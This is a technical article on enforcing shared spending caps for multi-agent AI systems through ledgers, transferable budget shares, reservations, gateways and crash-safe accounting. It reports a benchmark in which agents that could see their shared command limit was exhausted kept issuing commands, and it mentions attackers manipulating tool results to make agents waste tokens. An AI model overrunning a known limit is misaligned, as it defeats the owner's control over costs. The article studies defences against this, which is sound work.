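Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that independent checks cannot enforce a cap on a shared total. If two agents share an unspent budget of 10, each can spend 6 because that amount is within the budget, but together they spend 12. If each agent compares only its own spending with the cap, the worst-case total is the cap multiplied by the number of agents, so five agents sharing a $1.00 cap can spend $5.00. Adding checks between the agents doesn't help if none of them covers the total.

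### When machines have to coordinate

Heng's proposition uses a notion from database theory. Some databases keep copies of the same data on several machines, let each copy accept changes separately and merge the copies later. A set of operations is *invariant-confluent* for a rule if this always works. Suppose two copies start from the same valid state and each makes changes that keep it valid. With I for the rule and ⊔ for the merge, the operations must satisfy:

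I(s₁) and I(s₂) ⇒ I(s₁ ⊔ s₂)

Machines can keep a shared rule without consulting each other if merging their valid copies of the data always produces a valid result. A spending cap does not meet this condition. Suppose the cap is $1.00, $0.70 is settled, and two machines each reserve $0.30 for a call. Each copy shows $1.00, which is valid, but the merged total is $1.30.

Settlement passes the test because it never raises the sum of settled and reserved money, as long as each call stays within its maximum. A machine must reach the ledger to reserve money before a call, but if it then loses contact, it can therefore settle the finished call in its own records and report it later. Until the report arrives, the ledger shows less money left than there is, which may block a call but can't break the cap.

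Heng also tested shared limits on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work together. The team shared a limit of 20 commands. Each condition had five runs with the same model on the same task.

| Control | Runs over the limit | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Agents see the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| A ledger refuses command 21 | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
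| Executor may run 14, verifier 6 | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

When the agents could see the count, simultaneous checks cannot explain most of the overshoot. If each of the three agents had at most one command open, a race could have taken the total only to 22, but it reached 29. The agents evidently saw that the limit was exhausted and kept going. The experiment is therefore good evidence for refusing calls instead of just displaying a total, but it doesn't measure how often such races occur.

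In an earlier round, a guard had no effect because it counted entries in the task's internal ledger instead of commands. Teams issued 22 to 67 commands despite a limit of 20.

### A central ledger or separate shares

A central ledger applies the reservation rule to the shared budget. It is as exact as the ledger for a single agent, but every machine has to contact it before every call. If it fails, all the agents have to stop. Keeping several copies that decide by majority vote protects against the loss of one copy, but machines that can reach only a minority of the copies still cannot spend.

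The alternative is to divide the budget beforehand into budget shares, each of which one agent or machine may spend without coordinating with the others. The shares add up to no more than the cap, so total spending stays within it even if the agents or machines never communicate.

Splitting a budget into small shares wastes some of it. The table shows the $1.00 cap divided equally among agents that each make one call at a time. A call usually costs $0.10 and can cost at most $0.30.

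| Agents | Share of each | Calls per agent | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 8 | $0.80 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 3 | $0.60 |
| 3 | $0.33 | 1 | $0.30 |
| 5 | $0.20 | 0 | $0.00 |

With five agents, no agent's share covers the maximum cost of one call, so the monitor refuses every call. Khan's split budget failed for the same reason. Each busy agent can leave almost $0.30 unspent, so n agents can leave almost n times that amount. The unspent amount matters less under a large cap. With $100, five equal shares allow $99.00 of spending, compared with $99.80 from a central ledger.

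More of the budget goes unused when agents are idle. If only one of the five has work to do, it can spend at most $20 of the $100, so whoever divides the budget has to guess which agents will need it. In Heng's test, the split was 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier. Four of five runs passed the full grading with that split, compared with two of five under the ledger. The ledger runs also had an additional check on the verifier's sign-off, so the difference does not show that shares are better.

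### From escrow to transferable shares

Moving unused money between shares avoids much of this waste. The idea goes back to O'Neil's escrow method of 1986, which let many database transactions change the same number, such as the stock of a popular product, at once. The method applies the reservation rule to goods. Each transaction sets aside the quantity it may need, and another can proceed if there would be enough stock left for it even after every open transaction used all it had set aside.

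O'Neil's method protects a number in one database. Bounded counters extend it to copies on several machines by giving each machine rights to use part of the total. A machine can spend its own rights without contact and can send unused rights to another:

rights left = initial rights + rights received − rights sent − rights used

Only the machine that owns the rights can use them or transfer them to another machine, so its record of what it has used and transferred is always current. Its record of rights received may be out of date, so its count of the rights it has may be too low but never too high.

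Suppose two agents start with $0.50 each. A call usually costs $0.10, but an agent needs more than $0.20 to start one. Agent A makes three calls at the usual price and has $0.20 left, too little for a fourth. Agent B has made no calls and sends A $0.20. Agent A can now make two more calls at the usual price before it is back at $0.20. Agent B still has $0.30, enough for one call.

The sender has to deduct the money before the recipient adds it to its own budget. Otherwise, both could spend the same $0.20. Neither can use the money between those two steps.

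### Zhu and Wang's conservation protocol

Agents add a complication that a plain counter does not cover, because a machine may crash or lose contact while a paid call is under way. The protocol of Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, combines transferable shares with reservations for such calls. Its invariant is that six amounts always add up to the budget originally issued:

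available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Available money is in an agent's share and can be spent. Money in transit has left one share but not yet reached another. Reserved money covers a call that the machine has not yet cleared for sending. Quarantined money covers a call that the provider may have received. Committed money has paid for finished calls. Forfeited money covered calls whose outcome nobody could establish, and an administrator has permanently written it off.

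The equation holds separately for each resource, so a budget can include both cents and calls. Dollars cannot silently pay for extra calls.

The protocol works as follows:

1. The issuer creates the budget and assigns all of it to the first agent.
2. To fund another agent, the sender deducts the amount from its share and records a transfer with its own identifier, in one atomic step. The money is now in transit.
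3. The recipient accepts by changing the transfer's status from "pending" to "accepted". The sender can cancel only by changing "pending" to "cancelled", and only if it can rule out a later acceptance. The status can change once, so the two cannot both get the money. Repeated messages with the same identifier have no further effect.
4. Before a call, the agent's machine reserves the call maximum and stores a full description of the call.
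5. Just before sending, it moves the reservation to quarantine and signs a permit for that exact call.
6. A gateway in front of the provider checks the permit and accepts the call. If the same request arrives again, the gateway returns the earlier outcome instead of running the call twice.
7. A signed receipt settles the call. The actual cost becomes committed, and the rest returns to the share.

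Zhu and Wang quarantine the money (step 5) before sending the call (step 6) because sending first would risk a paid call with no money set aside for it. They accept that if the machine crashes between the two steps, the money is stuck until the gateway confirms that the call never ran.

The table tracks a $1.00 budget that a parent agent divides among itself and two child agents. Amounts are in cents, and "held" is the total of reserved and quarantined money.

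| Event | Parent | Child A | Child B | In transit | Held | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent sends 40 to each child | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Both accept | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A issues a call | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The call returns at 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A's next call returns at 30 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
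| B issues a call, no reply arrives | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| B gives its free 10 to the parent | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Parent issues a call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Every row adds up to 100. The parent's original $0.20 was not enough for a call, but B's transfer makes one possible. B's unanswered call stays charged at its maximum, so total spending is at most $1.00 even if both open calls reach their maximum cost.

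Shares can also merge, for example when two agents hand their results and remaining money to a common reviewer. If both agents report the parent's last $0.20 as available, adding their balances would count it twice. Zhu and Wang treat each cent as a separate right with exactly one owner, and they allow a merge to combine only shares that have no cent in common.

### Proofs, assumptions and tests

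Zhu and Wang prove the invariant by induction. At the start, each cent has one owner. Every later step either changes nothing or moves a cent from one owner to another, so no step can create or lose money. A group of sub-agents can therefore never hold more than it received from outside.

This alone does not limit what the provider charges. A second theorem connects the ledger to actual spending. It covers every call that passes through the gateway:

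actual cost of settled calls + maxima of unsettled calls ≤ issued budget

The theorems hold even if messages are lost, delayed, duplicated or reordered, and even if machines crash at any point, provided that the machines keep the records they have already saved. If a controller gives up on a machine, it can raise a generation number at the gateway, which then accepts no new calls under the old number. Calls that the gateway had already accepted stay charged.

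The theorems do not cover corrupted ledgers or a dishonest gateway. They also assume that agents cannot bypass the gateway, that receipts are complete and that no call costs more than its maximum. If a provider only reports its own usage, the guarantee applies to the reported amount, which may differ from the invoice. Many paid services would need an additional gateway with reliable receipts for the full guarantee to apply.

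Zhu and Wang also checked small models of the protocol with a program that tries every possible sequence of events. The main model has two units of budget, two agents and 16,592 reachable states. The search found no violation, and a second implementation reached the same number of states. However, this model cannot test the invariant thoroughly, because it gives each unit a single location, so a unit can never appear in two places. A separate model of transfers and merges does allow duplicates, but it has only 21 states.

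The checks detected faults the researchers planted. One faulty version merged outdated transfer records without testing them for overlap, and the model ended up with eight spendable rights when only four existed.

The researchers ran a working prototype through ten crash and delay scenarios, each with a separate ledger and gateway. They killed processes nine times, and an independent checker found no violations in the 284 recorded entries. These tests support the claim that a ledger can recover after a crash. But the prototype does not transfer money between machines or merge shares, so the evidence that shares can be moved safely comes from the proof and the small models.

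### Budgets inside budgets

A parent may want to limit each child without setting money aside for it. With nested budgets, the monitor charges a sub-agent's call to the sub-agent and to every agent above it. The published protocols say little about this arrangement, but the reservation rule extends to it directly. For a call with maximum m, the monitor requires

Sₓ + Rₓ + m ≤ Bₓ

for the calling agent and each of its ancestors x. If any of these checks fails, the monitor refuses the call and reserves nothing. Sₓ and Rₓ include the calls of all x's descendants.

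Suppose the parent has a cap of $1.00 and each of its two children has a cap of $0.60. The children's caps add up to $1.20, so they could not both be shares of the parent's $1.00. The table shows settled plus reserved money for each agent.

| Event | Child A | Child B | Parent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proposes two calls | $0.60 | $0.00 | $0.60 | allow |
| A proposes a third | would be $0.90 | $0.00 | would be $0.90 | refuse, A's cap |
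| B proposes a call | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.90 | allow |
| B proposes a second | $0.60 | would be $0.60 | would be $1.20 | refuse, parent's cap |
| A's first call returns at $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.70 | settle for A and parent |
| B proposes its second call again | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.00 | allow |

If the monitor charged calls only to the children's budgets, the children could together spend $1.20, which exceeds the parent's $1 limit. If it charged calls only to the parent's budget, one child could spend the whole dollar. Charging both budgets lets either child spend up to $0.60 without reserving that amount for a child that may never need it.

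Checking a call against every budget in the chain takes more coordination than giving each child a share. All the checks and reservations along the chain must form one atomic step, or two children can both use the parent's last $0.30. If the ledgers are on different machines, the calling agent's machine has to reach all of them before each call. An agent spending from its own share doesn't have to reach the other ledgers, because the parent has already deducted the money.

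A developer should not use both methods for the same spending. If the parent reserves $0.60 for a child's whole task and the monitor also charges each of the child's calls to the parent, the same spending counts twice against the parent's budget.

*Agent libOS* keeps budgets for a tree of agent processes and gives the processes spending ceilings, which a child may inherit or tighten but not loosen. A ceiling alone does not protect the total, because two children can each be allowed to spend $0.60 when the parent has only $0.60 left. Zhu and Wang make the same objection to signed credentials that state a maximum amount. An agent can copy one to several children, and each copy remains valid on its own.

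### When the network splits

A network failure can divide the machines into groups that still work but cannot reach each other. Suppose two machines both have a record that $0.30 of their shared $1.00 budget is left, enough for one call, and then lose contact. If only one of them receives a request, it should approve it, because the budget covers the call. If both receive one, neither can detect the other's request, so both approve and the total may reach $1.30.

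Zhu and Wang use this argument to prove that no protocol can let either machine spend the last unassigned unit during a split and also guarantee that only one does. Deciding at random doesn't help, because both machines may approve the spend.

Suppose the two machines have settled $0.40 of the $1.00 cap and have no open calls when the network splits. The central ledger is on machine 1.

| Policy during the split | Machine 1 can spend | Machine 2 can spend | Highest total |
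|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse calls without the ledger | $0.60 | nothing | $1.00 |
| Spend only local shares of $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $1.00 |
| Continue from the last known balance | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.60 |

If the network breaks into p groups that all continue from the same settled total S, the worst case is

S + p · (B − S)

A split early in a run is therefore the most dangerous. With nothing spent, two groups can use $2.00.

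Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, each group can spend at most what its members held when the network split. A transfer between groups stays in transit until the groups reconnect or the sender can safely cancel it. A group that runs out of budget has to refuse calls, possibly forever if the connection never returns.

Some owners may accept a small overshoot to keep work going. For example, the designer could let machine 2 make one call without contacting the ledger, which raises the worst case from $1.00 to $1.30. If $1.00 is a hard limit, the extra $0.30 has to be set aside from that dollar beforehand. The central ledger would then manage $0.70, and machine 2 would hold $0.30 for use during a split. If no split happens, machine 2 can return the money for the agents to use near the end of the run.

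## Calls that time out, fail, are retried or are refused

When the reply to a paid call does not arrive, the monitor has no evidence of whether the provider ran the call. Zhu and Wang show that returning the call's reservation to the budget is then unsafe, however long the program waits first. Many programs would still treat the call as failed after a while and return the reservation.

### Why no timeout makes a refund safe

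Suppose the agent with the $1.00 cap has $0.70 settled and sends a search, for which the monitor reserves the last $0.30. Two things could then happen:

| Time | The request gets lost | The reply is late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The monitor reserves $0.30 and sends the search | The monitor reserves $0.30 and sends the search |
| 1 second | The network drops the request | The provider runs the search and charges $0.30 |
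| 60 seconds | The monitor has received nothing | The monitor has received nothing |
| 90 seconds | Still nothing | The reply arrives |

After 60 seconds the monitor has the same trace whether the request got lost or the reply was late, so it must make the same decision in both cases. If it returns the $0.30, the agent can send another search. Total spending is then at most $1.00 if the request got lost, but it can reach $1.30 if the reply was late. A two-minute timeout would cover this delay, but a later reply could take three minutes.

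The refund can also allow another agent to make an extra call. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator may make two payments and allots one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so A's controller returns the apparently unused allotment to the coordinator, and B uses it to make a second payment. A's payment then completes, which makes three payments under a limit of two.

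A crashed machine or an expired lease (a right to act for a limited time) does not justify a refund either, because the provider may have accepted the call before the machine failed. When Zhu and Wang deliberately added a refund after a timeout to their model, an exhaustive search found a call that no budget covered within five steps.

### Evidence that a call cost nothing

The monitor can settle the call if the provider reports its cost. To return the whole reservation, the monitor needs proof that the call had no effect and never will. An answer such as "no record of this request" is not enough, because the request may still be on its way, so the provider also has to reject it if it arrives later. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the gateway first stops accepting calls from the old generation and then certifies that it never accepted the call in question.

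The monitor can sometimes release a reservation using only its own records. If its software always saves a "ready to send" mark before sending a call, a reservation without that mark belongs to a call that was never sent. This is why Zhu and Wang's protocol separates reserved from quarantined money, a distinction that a clean-up job would ignore if it released every old reservation.

Without either kind of proof, the monitor has to keep the reservation. A later refund from the seller is no substitute, because the agent will already have exceeded its limit and the seller may refuse.

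### Agent libOS and recovery after a crash

*Agent libOS* applies these rules to a program that may crash at any time. Before sending an operation to a provider, it saves the reservation together with a record of what it is about to do. After a restart, it settles each operation according to what it can establish:

| What the records show | What happens to the reservation |
|---|---|
| The operation certainly did not start | Release it |
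| The operation ran, and its usage is known | Charge the actual usage |
| The operation may have run, and nobody measured its usage | Charge the maximum |

Suppose the agent has $0.10 in settled spending and three reservations of $0.30 each when its program crashes. According to the records, it never sent the first call, it sent the second but received no reply, and the third cost $0.10. After the restart, the ledger releases the first reservation and charges $0.30 for the second call and $0.10 for the third. Settled spending is now $0.50, which leaves $0.50 of the agent's $1.00 budget. A ledger kept only in memory would have lost all three reservations in the crash.

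Agent libOS does not automatically repeat a call whose outcome is unclear. If the provider offers a receipt and the developer has installed a function to look it up, the system can use the receipt to find out what happened. It must check the receipt before clearing old reservations, because the receipt may show which ones are safe to release. If the outcome can't be determined, it stays "unknown", and a long-running task can stop and alert its operator.

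Its preliminary budget checks set no money aside, so they leave nothing to release when a call fails and offer no protection after a crash. If a check shows $0.30 free and the program crashes after sending a search, a check after the restart would show the same $0.30 free while the search is still running. The saved reservation prevents this. It also remains if the accounting fails after a call finishes, so the system can settle the call later.

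Charging the maximum and keeping the reservation count the same against the cap, since the agent can't spend the $0.30 in either case. But if a receipt for $0.10 turns up a day later, an open reservation can still settle at that amount, while a maximum charge has to be corrected.

### Three bills for one call

A client library, the ready-made code a program uses to contact a provider, may retry a failed request without notifying the program. The monitor then counts only one call even though the provider receives several.

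In a hypothetical example, a library retries a call up to twice and times out each attempt after 60 seconds. The agent has $0.70 in settled charges and proposes a search that costs $0.30. The provider completes all three attempts, but only the last reply arrives in time.

| Attempt | Result | Provider's charge | Monitor's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply too late | $0.30 | $0.30 reserved |
| 2 | Reply too late | $0.30 | $0.30 reserved |
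| 3 | Reply in time | $0.30 | $0.30 settled |

The ledger shows exactly $1.00 spent, while the owner owes $1.60. At the usual price, the three attempts would have cost $0.30 together, so this search would not have exceeded the cap. But the ledger would have recorded only $0.10, and the missing $0.20 could take the agent over the cap later.

With h hidden retries, one call can cost up to (h + 1) · m. The monitor could reserve that amount ($0.90 here), but it would then refuse the agent's third search even if the first two had cost the usual price. Turning off the library's retries and sending each new attempt through the monitor is usually better. OpenAI's controller refuses to send a request unless automatic retries are off.

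Agent libOS instead treats several attempts to reach a model as one logical call. It records the attempts, but according to its design documentation, its counters do not give the exact number of requests or the amount billed. A developer who wants a cap in dollars would have to account for the attempts separately.

### When a retry needs its own reservation

Some providers accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and return the earlier outcome instead of running it again. Whether a retry needs more money depends on such a key and on what happened to the first attempt:

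| First attempt | Reservation for the retry |
|---|---|
| The provider certainly rejected it without a charge | Reuse the first reservation |
| The outcome is unclear, and there is no key | Keep the first reservation and make a second |
| The outcome is unclear, but the provider charges only once per key | Use the first reservation for both attempts |
| It failed but still cost money | Settle the first attempt and make a new reservation |

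If the agent has $0.70 in settled charges and its last $0.30 is reserved for a search whose outcome is unknown, the monitor can allow a retry only if it carries an idempotency key, because then the retry can't add to the cost.

The key has to stay the same across attempts, which is easy to get wrong when the model decides to retry. If the model reads an error message and proposes the same search again, the agent's software may treat this as a new call and give it a new key. The provider then runs and charges for both calls. If the provider deletes keys after a day, a retry two days later also counts as a new call. The developer should also check how the provider bills repeated requests, since it may charge a separate fee for returning a stored answer.

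Zhu and Wang point out that a key does not allocate money, so two calls with different keys can both rely on the last $0.30 unless the ledger assigns it to one of them. Their gateway therefore ties each key to one reservation, one provider and the exact content of the call, and rejects any request that uses the key for anything else.

### Cancelled streams

If the usage report for a cancelled answer never arrives, the text received so far gives only a minimum for what the provider produced, because more may have been in transit or hidden as reasoning. Zhu and Wang stress that a cancellation does not prove that the charge was zero, so the whole reservation has to stay until the actual usage is known.

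They suggest dividing a stream into smaller parts, each with its own reservation, so that a lost report affects only one part. This works well if the provider can continue an answer without charging for the input again, but it can be expensive otherwise. In the earlier example, the 40,000 input tokens cost $0.16, so fetching the answer in seven requests would cost at least $1.12 for input alone, unless the provider charged less for repeated text.

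### How unclear reservations use up a budget

Under the $1.00 cap, three lost replies can tie up $0.90 and leave the agent unable to make another call. OpenAI's controller avoids this gradual loss by ending the run after the first unclear charge, but that is impractical for a monthly budget that many runs share.

In the table, an agent makes one call after another from a $100 budget. Each completed call costs $0.10, and each call whose reply is lost permanently ties up $0.30. The figures are rounded averages.

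| Replies lost | Completed calls | Tied up | Recoverable if lost calls cost $0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 998 | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | 970 | $2.90 | $2.00 |
| 5% | 860 | $13.60 | $9.10 |
| 20% | 570 | $42.90 | $28.60 |

Losing 1% of replies makes little difference, but losing 20% reduces the number of calls the agent completes to little more than half. An agent could also tie up its own budget, deliberately or through a fault, by starting calls that never finish. Zhu and Wang's protocol prevents overspending but does not prevent this, so they recommend limiting how much each sub-agent can reserve.

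Releasing reservations after an hour would free the money, but each one may belong to a call that did run. If u reservations expire in this way, then

final total ≤ B + u · m

Three expired reservations could therefore take the agent with the $1.00 cap to $1.90. Expiry is more useful if the provider enforces a deadline. Suppose the provider refuses to start a request after 12:05 and stops every search within ten minutes. By 12:15 the call must be over, so its cost can't rise any further. It may already have cost $0.30, so the monitor needs a record from the provider before returning any money.

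The provider's bill can supply that record. If it lists every request with an identifier, the monitor can settle each unclear call at its actual cost. A daily total can also be enough. Suppose the ledger shows $0.50 settled and two unclear reservations of $0.30 each, and the final bill for the day is $0.60. The two calls cost $0.10 together, so the monitor can return $0.50 to the budget without knowing which of them ran.

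This calculation requires a complete bill that covers the same calls as the ledger. If other runs use the same account, it is impossible to tell whose calls the extra $0.10 paid for. OpenAI's daily cost totals are therefore of little use for a ten-minute run, but they can help with a monthly budget that has its own account or project. The comparison would also reveal hidden retries, as in the example of the three bills, where the ledger shows $1.00 and the invoice $1.60.

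### What a refusal costs

The provider doesn't charge for a tool call that the monitor refuses, but the agent usually has to make another paid model call to process the refusal and choose the next step. If the model proposes the same tool call again, the monitor refuses it again, which usually leads to another paid model call.

Suppose the agent has spent $0.50 and proposes two searches that are useful only together. The pair could cost up to $0.60, so the monitor refuses it. The model reads the error, proposes the same pair and receives another refusal. Each model call costs $0.10 but could cost up to $0.30. After three of these calls, the agent has spent $0.80, and the monitor has to refuse the next model call too, so the agent can't write its report.

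The cap holds because the monitor also counts model calls. A monitor that counted only tool calls would not stop this loop, because a refused call adds nothing to its ledger.

A refusal message should give the model the remaining balance and state whether waiting could help. The model needs a different plan after "Two searches are still open, try again when they return" than after "this task has no money left for searches". The message may not change the model's behaviour, so the agent's software should also end the run, or remove the tool from the model's options, after a fixed number of refusals.

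The monitor can also reserve money for a final answer. If it holds back $0.30 of the $1.00 cap, the agent has $0.70 to spend on other calls. The agent can then make five calls at the usual price instead of eight, but it can always afford one last model call to report what it has found.

### A separate budget for recovery

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that similarly sets aside a budget for recovering from interruptions, but counts tokens instead of dollars. The system is meant to protect agents against outsiders who manipulate tool results to make them waste tokens. It reserves the maximum number of tokens before each model call and keeps them reserved if the call's token use is unclear.

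The system divides a task into subtasks in advance and gives each one a token budget once. Restarting or renaming a subtask does not renew its budget. At the start of the run, it also splits the total cap H into a recovery pool R₀ and an ordinary budget E₀:

R₀ = ⌊ρH⌋, E₀ = H − R₀

Here ρ is the share set aside for recovery. With ρ = 0.3 and a cap of $1.00, the agent would have $0.70 for ordinary work and $0.30 for recovery.

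Recovery can start when a subtask runs out of money, repeats itself without progress or hits a temporary fault. The system then works as follows:

1. It stops ordinary spending and establishes which operations took place. It keeps the results of completed operations and repeats an operation only if it has confirmed that the operation did not run.
2. It starts the model with a fresh text that contains only verified facts, so the agent does not have to pay to reread the failed attempts.
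3. It pays for the attempt from the recovery pool, which nothing can refill. Unused reservations return to that pool.
4. It counts the attempt towards a limit K for the whole run, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on customer-service and similar tasks from an existing benchmark, using two models. They compared it with an agent that had the same division into subtasks but no token budgets or recovery. Without attacks, the controls had little effect overall:

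| Model | Tasks completed, without and with controls | Tokens per task, without and with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76%, 76% | 179,400, 179,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83%, 86% | 139,300, 137,400 |

At the highest level of each attack on the Qwen agent, the controls reduced token use by 5.1% to 76.9%. Their effect on the agent's task completion rate ranged from a drop of 14 percentage points to a rise of 5.

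The test most relevant to ordinary failures gave the agent one to four false timeout errors per task. The agent completed 55% of the tasks with recovery and 31% when the researchers turned recovery off but kept the other controls. In the other two tests, recovery raised the completion rate from 21% to 58% and from 23% to 64%.

In the timeout test, the agent with all the controls and the agent with none differed by only about half a percentage point on average across the four levels. Much of the gain from recovery therefore probably comes from undoing interruptions that the controls caused. The controls also saved few tokens. At the highest level, the agent used 207,200 tokens per task with them and 218,300 without them.

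The recovery attempts used between 19% and 39% of the pool, so most of the money set aside stayed unspent even when the agent was under attack. A smaller pool might have covered the average run, but some runs could have needed more. The method also requires a way to check whether a subtask is complete, such as looking up an order in a database. An agent compiling a market summary has no such record, so its developer would need another way to decide which work to keep after an interruption.
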